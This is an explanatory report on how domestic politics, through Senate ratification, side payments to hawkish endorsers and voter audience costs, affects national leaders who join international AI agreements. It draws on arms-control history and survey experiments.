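# Domestic political risk for national leaders who join international AI agreements

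## What leaders sign, and how they lose office

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between governments about how they will build, test, use or limit AI systems. Leaders who make such commitments also need support at home, where some people may object. Legislators can refuse to approve the deal. Companies may complain that it slows them down but not their foreign competitors, and security officials may warn that inspections would show rivals how the country's best systems work. Domestic political risk is the chance that a leader loses support or office because of objections like these.

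No binding agreement limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has yet tested a leader's hold on office, and no leader is known to have gained or lost office over a binding AI agreement of any kind. Scholars' knowledge of these risks comes from older subjects such as arms control, trade and climate, and it applies to AI only by analogy.

### Forms of commitment

Governments can make international commitments in several legal forms, and the form largely determines who at home gets a say. US practice is unusually complicated. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide written for Congress, sets out the categories.

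In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states. In American usage, the word covers only agreements that two-thirds of the Senate must approve before the president can ratify them, which means accepting them as legally binding. The Senate can attach conditions, and the president cannot ratify without accepting them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty in the wider sense. According to the organisation's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page, it is the world's first internationally binding legal text on the subject.

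An executive agreement is as binding on the United States under international law as a treaty, but it doesn't need a two-thirds Senate vote. Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that more than 90% of US international agreements take this form. Some rest on legislation passed by both houses, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did. Others rest on an earlier treaty, or on the president's own constitutional powers, as did the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. A clear AI example is hard to find. The closest are data-sharing agreements with foreign governments, which Congress authorised in advance through the 2018 CLOUD Act.

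A US president who wanted to limit AI without a Senate vote might use an executive agreement, but arms control has usually been done by treaty. A US statute dating from 1961 generally bars the executive from agreeing to limit armed forces or armaments in a "militarily significant" way except by treaty or with further legislation, and the Senate has taken an even stricter line when approving arms treaties. A cap on military AI would seem to fall under the statute. A cap on the computing power that a private company may use to train a chatbot is much less obviously a limit on armaments, so a president might be tempted to use an executive agreement. But the State Department's criteria for choosing between the two forms include the preference of Congress and the degree of risk to the nation as a whole. A president who bypassed the Senate could expect a fight over the agreement's form as well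 as its content. Barack Obama's administration faced a fight over form when it joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote.

A political declaration is a joint statement that creates no legal obligation. The current AI example is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026 (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). Declarations can still carry moral and political weight. Mulligan gives the example of the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 nations made non-binding promises on borders and human rights. US presidents claim the authority to make such promises without Congress, and Congress has disputed for decades how far that authority goes. Since September 2023, the executive has had to report and publish non-binding instruments that could significantly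 affect foreign policy. The rule exempts instruments that rest on defence or intelligence authorities, and some understandings about AI might well rest on those.

A dialogue or an incident channel is an even lighter commitment, in which governments agree only to talk, or to warn each other when something goes wrong. The United States announced both with China in September 2026, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These arrangements give a legislature very little to vote down, but they can still be controversial. In 1969 a Senate committee complained of "commitment by accretion", meaning a series of executive statements, none of them binding alone, that together come to feel like an obligation.

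### From signature to withdrawal

A leader's signature on a treaty usually does not bind the country, but it attracts press coverage, which exposes the leader mainly to criticism from political rivals and commentators. Ratification also involves legislators, who can block the treaty.

Ratification can come long after signing. The European Union signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened, and the Council of Europe (2026) recorded its ratification about twenty months later, on 15 May 2026. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but in June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page still showed no ratification by either. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). A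 leader can therefore take credit for signing and leave the harder step of ratification to a successor.

Carrying out an agreement brings a different set of opponents. Many treaty provisions are not "self-executing", which means American courts will not enforce them until Congress passes a law putting them into effect. A president who has barely won the support of two-thirds of the Senate may then also need a majority in the House of Representatives. By this stage the duties are specific, and a company that had no strong view on a principle of "responsible development" may strongly oppose having an inspector at its data centre.

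Withdrawal reverses the politics of joining, because the people with something to lose are now those who supported the agreement or have adapted to it. A leader who made a personal, public promise may also lose domestic support for breaking it, a loss that political scientists call an audience cost. A successor who never made the promise should find leaving easier.

### How leaders lose office

Goemans (2008) argued in *Which Way Out?* that what happens to leaders after they leave office is important, and that political scientists often overlook it by assuming that leaders choose policies to stay in power as long as possible. He separated regular exits, which follow a country's normal rules, from irregular ones such as coups, which involve force or the threat of it, and treated ill health as a separate category. About 8% of leaders later suffered exile, jail or death after a regular exit,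 compared with 80% after an irregular one.

What leaders expect to happen to them after losing office could matter a great deal for a risky agreement. In earlier work on the First World War, Goemans argued that this expectation led German and Russian leaders to keep fighting a war they knew they were losing. By the same reasoning, a prime minister whose worst case is losing an election and returning to private life can risk signing an unpopular AI agreement more easily than a ruler who has to worry about a military coup.

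A leader's departure counts as failure only if it results from electoral defeat, forced resignation, replacement by a challenger or a coup, not from retirement or term limits. Licht (2022), in *Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015*, built a dataset on legal removals because existing records concentrated on the violent and dramatic ones. The project's page, *Regular Turnover Details*, gives the example of a leader who leaves because the constitution requires it and hands over to a long-expected successor, which should not be counted as a successful use of foreign pressure. It would likewise be a mistake to blame an AI agreement for the departure of a US president who signs it in a second term and leaves when the term ends.

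Who can remove a leader depends on the political system. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes any system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the leader's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. A leader loses office if enough coalition members defect to a rival and the leader cannot quickly replace them.

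In the United States in 1992, the selectorate was the whole electorate, and Bill Clinton's winning coalition was the roughly 43% who voted for him, or perhaps only enough of them to beat George H. W. Bush's 38%. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also gave every adult a vote, but Saddam depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan. One-party states tend to be similar to Iraq. Almost any Soviet citizen had a small chance of rising to prominence, but only a small group inside the party could bring down the general secretary.

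Supporters in a small coalition are loyal because the ruler can reward each of them richly with private benefits such as contracts, protection and licence for corruption. They also have no assurance of a place in the next ruler's circle if they defect, since so many others could fill it. A large coalition has too many people to reward individually, so the leader has to offer things that benefit everyone, such as security or economic growth, and supporters risk less by leaving.

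Data on time in office fit this account. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that nearly half of democratic leaders had left office within about a year of taking power, compared with about a third of autocrats. Almost no democratic leaders lasted more than eight years, while a quarter of autocrats did. The researchers acknowledged that their measure of coalition size was rough. The comparison also appears to count years in office regardless of why a leader left, so some of the democratic turnover is due to term limits.

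The theory does not address AI, but applying it to AI agreements suggests that leaders in the two systems face different risks. A democratic leader needs many voters to think that the agreement makes them safer, or at least no poorer. The leader of a one-party state can probably ignore public opinion for longer, but must consider what the agreement takes away from senior officers, security chiefs and party officials. An agreement that reduces their budgets or influence could endanger the leader even if the public approves of it.

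### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) gives the standard account of how domestic pressures affect international negotiations. It pictures each leader sitting at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers. A move that makes sense at one table can be foolish at the other. Any agreement reached abroad needs domestic approval, and Putnam called the set of possible agreements that would get it a country's win-set. Two countries can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

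An invented example shows how a deal can fall outside what legislators will approve. Two countries, A and B, are negotiating how many inspections a year each will allow at its largest data centres. A's parliament will accept no fewer than eight, because it thinks fewer would miss cheating. B has nine legislators, whose ceilings (the highest number each would vote for) are 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 12 and 14.

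Suppose a deal needs only a simple majority in B's legislature, which is five of nine votes. Any deal with up to nine inspections will pass, so the two governments can settle on eight or nine. If B's constitution instead requires two-thirds, which is six votes, only deals with seven or fewer inspections can pass. A deal at eight would then fail, even though A, B's leader and five of B's legislators would accept it.

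If A had been willing to accept six inspections, the two-thirds rule would not have prevented a deal. It would have ruled out eight and nine, leaving six or seven, which is closer to what B's sceptics wanted. A narrow win-set at home is therefore a bargaining advantage unless it is so narrow that agreement becomes impossible. Leaders have a reason to exaggerate how difficult their legislatures are, and the other side has a reason to exaggerate its doubts about whether the leader can deliver, so as to get a better offer. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader makes a promise in good faith but cannot get it approved, to distinguish them from cheating.

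Putnam used "ratification" loosely, for any domestic decision that an agreement needs in order to work, whether or not there is a vote. (Elsewhere in this report, the word has its legal meaning.) For example, trade unions can sink an austerity plan by refusing to cooperate with it. The process doesn't have to be democratic, either. In 1930, the Japanese military had a special role in deciding on the London Naval Treaty, under the prevailing reading of the constitution. So the two-table picture also applies to one-party states, although it is much harder for outsiders to see who is at the domestic table.

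The win-set also depends on what people expect to happen without a deal. Those who expect to do fine have little reason to accept an imperfect text. On AI, that presumably includes people who believe their country is comfortably ahead. Anyone who fears a catastrophe from an unchecked race should be willing to accept a much more flawed agreement.

### How an agreement can hurt or help a leader

An AI agreement can damage a leader if legislators block it, because the leader has then spent time and favours on a public failure. Sometimes the leader is to blame for the defeat. In 1919, President Woodrow Wilson refused certain reservations to the Versailles Treaty that the main allies could have accepted. Putnam judged that perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the treaty with those reservations.

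Voters may also punish a leader for an agreement that has already been concluded, but only if they care about it enough to let it sway their vote, and foreign policy competes with other issues. Goemans points out that Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush both lost elections after winning wars, because voters doubted them on the economy. If winning a war did not keep them in office, it seems doubtful that a technical agreement on AI would often decide an election by itself, in either direction.

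Checking compliance with an AI agreement may mean letting foreigners near a country's data centres, chips or models, so opponents can accuse the leader of leaking secrets and giving away the country's lead. The charge could hurt the leader even if it were false, since the evidence against it might be classified. Soldiers and intelligence officials would also take it seriously, and they matter most where the winning coalition is small. Goemans notes that officers may seize power to stop or overturn a peace treaty that threatens their interests, although he was writing about countries that had just lost a war, a far harsher situation than any AI agreement now in prospect would create.

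Agreements can also strengthen leaders. The benefits Putnam listed include the popularity a successful deal may bring and the rewards of its results, such as lower defence spending. He was most interested in how a deal abroad can let leaders do what they already wanted to do at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to stimulate the economy by 1% of national output. He privately favoured the policy, despite looking reluctant in public, but the finance ministry, his coalition partners and the bankers opposed it, so he "let himself be pushed" by the Americans. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices, a step that some of his own officials wanted and Congress had resisted.

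Similarly, a leader who cannot get stricter rules for domestic AI companies past the legislature might have a better chance if the same rules also bound the companies' foreign rivals. That would greatly weaken the objection that everyone else will race ahead. Leaders also sometimes gain at home by loudly rejecting a deal that another country has offered, as Putnam remarks in a footnote.

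## How legislators set a price for ratification

In the invented negotiation over data centre inspections, each legislator had a fixed ceiling that the leader could not change. Real leaders who are a few votes short usually bargain. They can offer a side payment, which is a concession on another matter in return for support. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) presents a mathematical model of such bargains in the US Senate and compares it with the history of four nuclear arms agreements. It concludes that some presidents have to concede much more than others for the same kind of treaty.

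Kreps and colleagues started from the old claim that only Richard Nixon could have gone to China. Nixon had a long record as an anti-communist, so few Americans suspected him of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972. He was a hawk, someone who gives more weight to military advantage over rivals than to the savings from restraint. A dove has the opposite priorities. Kreps and colleagues thought that Hubert Humphrey, who lost to Nixon in 1968, could have gone to China too, but that "his ticket would have been more expensive". The ratification premium is this extra cost to a dove.

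### Who knows what

The model has three American players. The president negotiates the treaty. The pivotal legislator is the senator whose vote decides whether the treaty reaches a two-thirds majority. The endorser is a senator who specialises in defence and whose judgement colleagues tend to follow. A rival state promises to cut its forces but may break the promise. The president and the endorser know whether it will, while the pivotal legislator can only estimate the odds.

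A formula gives each player's payoff for any level of military effort on the two sides:

U = (1 − m_D) + g · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

Here m_D is the share of the home country's resources that goes to the military, and m_F is the rival's share. The first part of the formula is what the country has left for everything else. The second part stands for whatever the two states compete over, such as territory or influence. The home country's portion of it depends on how its military effort compares with the rival's. The weight g measures how much the player cares about what is contested, so a more hawkish player has a higher g.

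The president first proposes a level of cuts, and the rival signs the treaty if the cuts are deep enough. The endorser then decides whether to support it, and the pivotal legislator votes. If the treaty passes, the home country makes its cuts, but the rival makes its own only if it was trustworthy from the start. If the treaty fails, both sides keep their current forces and the president suffers politically.

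Dovish presidents want to cut military spending anyway, and a treaty helps them justify the cuts. A president who is dovish enough would sign even knowing that the rival would cheat. Senators understand this, so they put little trust in a dovish president's assurance that a treaty is safe.

### A worked example

In an invented example, each side spends 25% of its resources on its military, and a treaty would cut each side's share to 20%.

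| Player | g | No treaty | Both sides cut | Rival cheats | Chance of compliance needed to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 1.022 | None |
| Moderate | 1 | 1.250 | 1.300 | 1.244 | 10% |
| Hawk | 2 | 1.750 | 1.800 | 1.689 | 55% |

Without a treaty, the dove's country has 0.75 left for civilian use and gets half of the contested good. That half is worth 0.25 to the dove, for a total of 1.00. If the dove's country cuts and the rival cheats, civilian resources rise to 0.80, and the country's share of the contested good falls to about 44%, worth 0.222 to the dove. The total is then 1.022, so the dove is better off despite the cheating.

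The moderate gains 0.05 if the rival keeps the treaty and loses less than 0.006 if the rival breaks it, so a 10% chance of compliance is enough. The hawk also gains 0.05 if the rival complies but loses 0.061 if it doesn't, so the hawk needs a 55% chance. For cuts of this size, the required chance is 1 − 0.9/g.

Suppose the president is the hawk. A hawk who knew the rival would cheat would refuse to sign, so the signature is good evidence that the treaty is safe. The same is true for a mild dove, with g just above 0.9, who would also lose a little from a broken treaty. The dove with g at 0.5 would sign whether or not the rival would cheat, so that president's signature would not reassure a doubtful senator.

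### Buying an endorsement

A hawkish senator who specialises in the subject can solve the dove's problem. Colleagues can trust this senator's endorsement because they know the senator would suffer from an unsafe treaty and has the information to recognise one. The senator also knows how much the president needs the endorsement, and can demand concessions in proportion.

Suppose now that the rival will go down to 0.20 only if the home country goes down to 0.15. The moderate, who is the pivotal legislator, would still prefer this treaty to no treaty if the rival complied (1.279 against 1.250), but not if it cheated (1.225 against 1.250). The payoff of the hawk, who is the endorser, falls from 1.750 with no treaty to 1.707 if the rival complies and to 1.600 if it cheats. To win the hawk's endorsement, the president must therefore compensate the hawk by at least 0.043 if the rival will comply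 and at least 0.150 if it will cheat.

The dovish president gains about 0.064 from the treaty if the rival complies and about 0.038 if it cheats. If a side payment takes as much from the president as it gives the endorser, the president gains enough to cover the payment needed for the endorsement only when the treaty is safe.

In the model, an endorsement can therefore be informative even when everyone knows that the president made a concession to get it. The pivotal legislator looks at the size of that concession. A hawk who settles for a modest one presumably expects the rival to comply, since the same hawk would have demanded far more to support a treaty that the rival was going to break. This inference works only if other senators can see what the endorser received.

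The endorser will settle for a smaller payment than the pivotal senator would because the endorser already knows whether the rival will comply. The senator doesn't know, and would have to worry that a president with an unsafe treaty was making the same offer. A payment to the senator would therefore have to be too large for such a president to match.

Without side payments, a dovish leader has to choose between shallow arms cuts that the hawkish endorser will accept and deeper cuts that the Senate may reject. The pivotal legislator must sometimes vote down even a good treaty, because a Senate that approved every treaty would encourage the leader to submit bad ones.

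Kreps and colleagues expected the concession to an endorser to be mostly military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. A favour on an unrelated subject would make the endorser's judgement on security look corrupt, whereas new weapons partly make up for the cuts. A dovish leader's treaty may therefore reduce a country's overall military effort by much less than its headline cuts.

### Nixon and Carter

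The first pair of agreements came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1972 Nixon signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year interim agreement limiting the construction of new missile launchers. Democrats controlled the Senate, but it approved each by 88 votes to 2.

Nixon did make concessions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, wanted new weapons in return for their support, and the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. But Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway". Senator Henry Jackson, the leading hawk among the Democrats, accepted a promise that the next treaty would correct the Soviet advantage in numbers.

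Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. He had promised in his inaugural address to move towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and then cancelled the B-1 bomber. Senator Henry Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, planned to run for president. White House aides predicted that he would want "a huge and well-publicized price" for his support, but he came out against the treaty.

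That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military affairs. Nunn and two colleagues wanted defence spending to grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, instead of the 3% Carter had requested. Carter publicly resisted over the summer, partly conceded in October, and in December announced an increase of about 4%. He later called Nunn's use of the treaty to extract the money "legitimate".

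Nunn still wasn't fully satisfied, and events were making the treaty harder to ratify. In August, news broke of a Soviet brigade in Cuba. Iranian revolutionaries took American diplomats hostage in November, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December. Carter withdrew the treaty. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the debate whom Kreps and colleagues cite, judged that the Senate would have approved it in mid to late August. In the model's terms, each crisis lowered senators' estimate of Soviet compliance and so raised what they demanded in return for ratification, until Carter could no longer provide it.

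Carter lost the 1980 election, but high inflation and the hostage crisis in Tehran make it hard to attribute his defeat to an arms treaty that never came to a vote.

### Bush and Obama

The second pair is a closer match. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. Barack Obama's New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550, but because its rules undercounted the warheads assigned to bombers, the Moscow Treaty's cuts were deeper by some counts.

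The Moscow Treaty had almost no provisions of its own for verifying that the other side complied. Senator John Kerry called it as "flimsy" a treaty as the Senate had ever considered. The administration replied that an older treaty's inspections were sufficient and that relations with Russia were good. The Senate approved the treaty 95 to 0 in March 2003.

Obama had publicly favoured a world without nuclear weapons, and Republican senators used this against him. Jeff Sessions argued that people with that philosophy would not negotiate effectively. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia in Obama's White House, told the researchers that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but that many didn't trust Obama to have got the best deal.

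The Obama administration focused on winning over Jon Kyl, a Republican who had opposed arms treaties for years. His party had in effect left the bargaining to him. When Obama sent New START to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons. After Republican gains in the November midterms, he added $4.1 billion, raising the ten-year total to about $85 billion. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence. Kyl turned against it anyway. Obama kept his funding promise and won over another Republican senator, Bob Corker, along with several former Republican secretaries of state. The Senate approved the treaty in December by 71 votes to 26, four more than the 67 needed if all 100 senators had voted.

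Voters had little to do with this price, and a senator could hold out for billions of dollars without most constituents noticing. Pew Research Center's *Public's Views on Lame-Duck Issues* (2010) reports that in early December of that year, only 16% of Americans had heard a lot about the treaty, 52% had heard a little and 31% had heard nothing. Among those who had heard of it, 54% wanted the Senate to approve it and 24% did not.

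Both comparisons support the idea of a premium, but neither isolates the effect of a president's dovishness. Carter's treaty was broader than Nixon's, and he sought approval while relations with Moscow were collapsing. Obama had to defend a new inspection system, and Russia had invaded Georgia since the Moscow Treaty. Nunn also doesn't quite fit as a hawkish endorser, because the ideological scores that Kreps and colleagues use put him slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. The cases show fairly convincingly that senators extracted concessions from Carter and Obama, but it is harder to tell how much the presidents' dovishness contributed.

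### Partisanship and the test ban treaty

Some senators may want a treaty to fail simply because it would be a success for a president of the other party. The model includes this as a fixed benefit from rejection. In the illustration with equal cuts, if the moderate gets a partisan benefit of 0.02, the chance of compliance this senator needs rises from 10% to 46%. If the benefit is above 0.05, the moderate would reject the treaty even if compliance were certain, because the treaty would then be worth only 0.05 to this senator.

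A moderate senator whose partisan benefit is 0.02 would vote the same way on this treaty as an unbiased senator with a g of about 1.67. Researchers therefore can't easily tell from a vote whether a senator feared Russia or disliked the president.

Polarisation raises the partisan benefit and widens the gap between a Democratic president and the pivotal senator. Either change makes more presidents look like doves, increases what they must offer for ratification and reduces the cuts they can achieve. Polarisation also gives presidents a stronger reason to avoid the Senate by using an executive agreement.

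Partisanship and a lack of bargaining both hurt the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996. Three years later the Senate rejected it, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, and only four Republicans voted for it. It was the first security treaty the Senate had voted down since Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* (1999).

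Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused for two years to hold hearings on the test ban treaty. Democrats threatened to hold up other business, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, surprised them by offering a vote within days, which they accepted. Kimball (2009), in *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, reports that opponents had by then quietly lined up the 34 senators they needed to block it. The White House had done very little to court Richard Lugar, John Warner and other Republicans whose support could have won over undecided colleagues.

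Clinton offered six "safeguards", including continued funding for the nuclear weapons laboratories and a promise to consider withdrawing from the treaty if they could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. The laboratories' directors supported the treaty only on these terms. But the timetable was too short for senators to negotiate over them in the way Obama's opponents would eleven years later.

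When defeat looked certain, 62 senators asked for a delay. A few conservatives blocked it. One of them, Bob Smith, said a postponement would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and "there is no conservative victory in that." His remark is unusually direct evidence of a partisan benefit. But Kimball advocated the treaty and may understate the substantive objections. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, had testified that confidence in the arsenal would decline without tests, and the laboratory directors admitted they could offer no guarantees.

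### Why ratification is slow

Treaties in trouble are rarely defeated outright and more often sit unratified for years. The best evidence on such delays comes from investment treaties. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) examines 2,595 bilateral treaties, signed from 1959 to 2007, that protect companies investing abroad. These treaties are very similar, so differences in ratification speed probably have more to do with politics than with content. About half took effect within two years of signing. One between France and Chad, signed in 1960, had still not taken effect in 2007.

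Formal approval rules made a large difference to how quickly treaties took effect. Almost all treaties were predicted to be in force within five years when neither government needed its legislature's approval, compared with about half when the stricter of the two countries required a majority in both chambers. The United States has an even stricter rule, which requires a two-thirds vote. Countries with more "veto players" (institutions or parties that can block policy changes) were also slower to ratify, although this effect was smaller.

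Some leaders sign agreements they have little hope of ratifying, to show supporters that they are trying or to use the signed text to shift the debate at home. Brazil signed fourteen investment treaties in the 1990s partly to shift its domestic debate, but ratified none of them. In other cases, leaders don't foresee the opposition to ratification. The US Senate quickly approved a 1992 investment treaty with Russia, but the Russian parliament never did, largely because the oil lobby opposed letting foreign competitors in.

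A leader's ideology matters less to ratification than the American cases might suggest. Vignoli and Onderco (2024), in *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties*, looked at 350 treaties deposited with the United Nations since 1945. They estimated that countries took 6.9 years to ratify under left-wing leaders and 7.4 under right-wing leaders. They found this gap only in democracies and only during the Cold War.

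The left is usually more dovish and yet ratifies slightly faster. This is compatible with the ratification premium, which concerns the concessions leaders must make rather than how quickly they ratify. Left-wing leaders may be keener on treaties and still have to make more concessions to ratify the ones that alarm hawks. Only 13 of the 350 treaties concern disarmament, while 74 concern transport and communications, where there is little fear of a surprise attack.

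### What would change for an AI treaty

The Senate has not voted on an AI treaty, so the model can only be applied to one by analogy. The direct evidence is limited to what politicians have said, mostly about talks with China, and it suggests that party is a poor predictor of who is a hawk. Semafor asked three senators about such talks in May 2026. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them. Andy Kim, a Democrat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and thought that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

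In September seventeen Democratic senators urged President Donald Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on standards for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Seventeen is about a quarter of the votes a treaty needs, though the request does not commit the senators to vote for the resulting agreement. The safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on later that month (CBS News, 2026) did not need their votes.

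The formula could be applied to AI by letting m stand for the share of resources that a country puts into advanced AI. The doves would be those who want to slow AI down at home whatever China does. A president with that reputation would have Carter's problem, and hawks would ask whether the treaty was just an excuse to slow down. The formula needs adjusting because, in the arms control version, the only benefit of restraint is the money saved, whereas many people who want to restrain AI think the technology could cause a catastrophe whoever builds it. A senator who shared that fear would need much less assurance about Chinese compliance than one who saw AI only as a race with China.

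Trump, like Nixon, might have a hawk's credibility with senators, but only if they believe that he would refuse a bad deal. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took a hawkish line in June 2026, describing China surpassing the United States as the "biggest risk" of AI, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). But after the Beijing summit in May, Senate Foreign Relations Democrats complained that Trump had failed to advance any objective important to Americans. Senators who suspected him of trading away security for commercial gains would want an independent endorser for his treaty too.

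The natural candidates to persuade undecided senators are colleagues who favour American leadership in AI and see classified intelligence. In November 2025 Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a resolution supporting the preservation of American "dominance" in AI (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). If both later backed an agreement with China, undecided senators would probably take notice. Senior military and intelligence officials could also help, as the Joint Chiefs did with nuclear treaties.

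All of these endorsers would need to know whether China was likely to comply, and the model assumes they know this. Satellites could count missile silos, but it is much less clear that anyone could say with confidence what a rival was training in its data centres. If endorsers are guessing, their endorsement is worth little however large the side payment, and better verification might win more votes than increasing it.

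Side payments would also be awkward. A president could promise more money for military AI, or a lot of computing power for government use. Obama could modernise nuclear weapons without breaking a limit on how many were deployed, but the same chips can often serve both a permitted military project and a prohibited training run. Promising computing power to win over hawks might therefore undo the agreement. Side payments would work better if the treaty restricted only one narrow activity, such as the largest training runs.

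Legislators might also demand tighter export controls on advanced chips in exchange for ratification. Senate Democrats were already pressing Trump for them when Xi visited in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). But new controls would directly restrict China, the other party to the treaty. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised, and the model leaves out the rival's reaction. China would very likely object to losing access to chips, and might walk away from the treaty.

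The model also leaves out companies and voters. Kreps and colleagues defended this omission for nuclear weapons, where few interest groups take part. They warned that in areas such as trade, where a deal creates commercial winners and losers, lobbies inform Congress themselves. The president then has to offer concessions to more people and has a smaller information advantage. AI looks more like trade. The companies that build frontier models know more about them than most officials do, and any of them could tell senators that a treaty was unworkable. A president who won over the Senate's leading hawk might still have to satisfy several companies.

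Public attention could also change the bargain. Obama's concessions to Republican senators drew little notice, partly because so few people were following the treaty. If an AI agreement were front-page news, senators might find it harder to trade their votes for defence money, and might worry more about how voters would judge them at the next election.

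## When voters punish leaders over international agreements

Few Americans followed the fight over New START, so it is poor evidence of how voters react to an agreement they have noticed. Political scientists have mostly studied that question with survey experiments. They randomly assign people to read slightly different versions of a short invented story, called a vignette, and then ask them to rate the leader in it. Because the assignment is random, any clear gap between the groups' ratings probably comes from the difference between the stories.

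Voters might punish a leader for making a deal with a rival, for breaking a deal, or for refusing one, and a leader who can safely do one of these may still be punished for another. The experiments on this concern military disputes, trade, climate and nuclear weapons, not AI.

### Making a deal with a rival

Mattes and Weeks (2019) found in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* that a leader can lose a lot of support by being conciliatory. They summarized the work for general readers in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020). In April and May 2017, 1,200 American adults read about a fictional president in 2027 who faced a dispute with China in the Arctic. The president was either a hawk or a dove, and either a Democrat or a Republican. In some versions the president withdrew US troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and in others the president kept to existing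 policy.

Withdrawal raised disapproval by 35.4 percentage points for a dove but by 12 points for a hawk. Voters therefore seem to treat doves much as senators do when they demand a ratification premium. Respondents were more confident that withdrawal was in the national interest when a hawk ordered it, and were more likely to see the hawk as a moderate.

Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, respondents punished both kinds of president, but the dove much more. If China cooperated, they rewarded the hawk but still penalised the dove, even though the policy had worked. Fear of being cheated therefore can't fully explain the dove's penalty.

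These figures probably overstate how much voters would punish a leader for signing an agreement. The fictional president withdrew troops without getting anything in return, whereas an agreement would bind China too. American opinion has also shifted since 2017. In 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 53% of Americans preferred friendly cooperation with China, the first majority for cooperation since 2019, while 44% preferred actively limiting its power.

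Voters' reactions also depend on the other country's leader. In a follow-up with 1,455 Americans in November 2019, Mattes and Weeks found more disapproval of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because respondents didn't trust the other side to keep its word. They explored this further in two experiments in 2021, with 2,186 and 2,389 respondents. In the scenario, a Russian leader closed some Arctic bases, and respondents said whether the United States should close some of its own.

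When the United States started out stronger in the Arctic, about 30% of respondents wanted to reciprocate a small gesture from a Russian hawk, and 16 percentage points more wanted to reciprocate the same gesture from a dove. When Russia started out stronger and stayed that way, only about 17% wanted to reciprocate a hawk's gesture, and barely more wanted to reciprocate a dove's. But average support for reciprocating rose from 18% to 44% if Russia closed so many bases that the United States came out ahead. If people think about AI in the same way, a deal that seems to preserve their country's lead should be much easier to defend than one that keeps it in second place.

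A leader's image can suffer even among voters who like the policy. Friedman (2022), in *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, used American election surveys to compare voters' judgments of candidates with their foreign policy preferences. Hawkish candidates had an advantage that agreement on policy didn't explain. It came from voters' belief that hawks were stronger leaders and was unrelated to whether they seemed decent or compassionate. A voter could therefore want limits on AI and still think a little less of the president who negotiated them.

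A deal's popularity also depends on its terms and on how the other side talks about it. Gottfried and Trager, in *A Preference for War*, found that a leader's popularity is sometimes highest when the two sides split a disputed good equally. Aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader made compromise look imposed from outside, and so less attractive politically. This preference for fairness might help an AI agreement with equal limits, although equal limits would be hard to define for two countries with different numbers of chips. A Chinese official who boasted about forcing the Americans to slow down could do a lot of political damage to the American president who signed the agreement.

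### Breaking a deal

The theory of audience costs began with military threats. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which a leader can attack, back down or escalate at each moment. Backing down hurts the leader more at home the longer the public confrontation has lasted. This harm, the audience cost, is separate from losing whatever the two countries were disputing, which the leader would lose even by conceding at the start.

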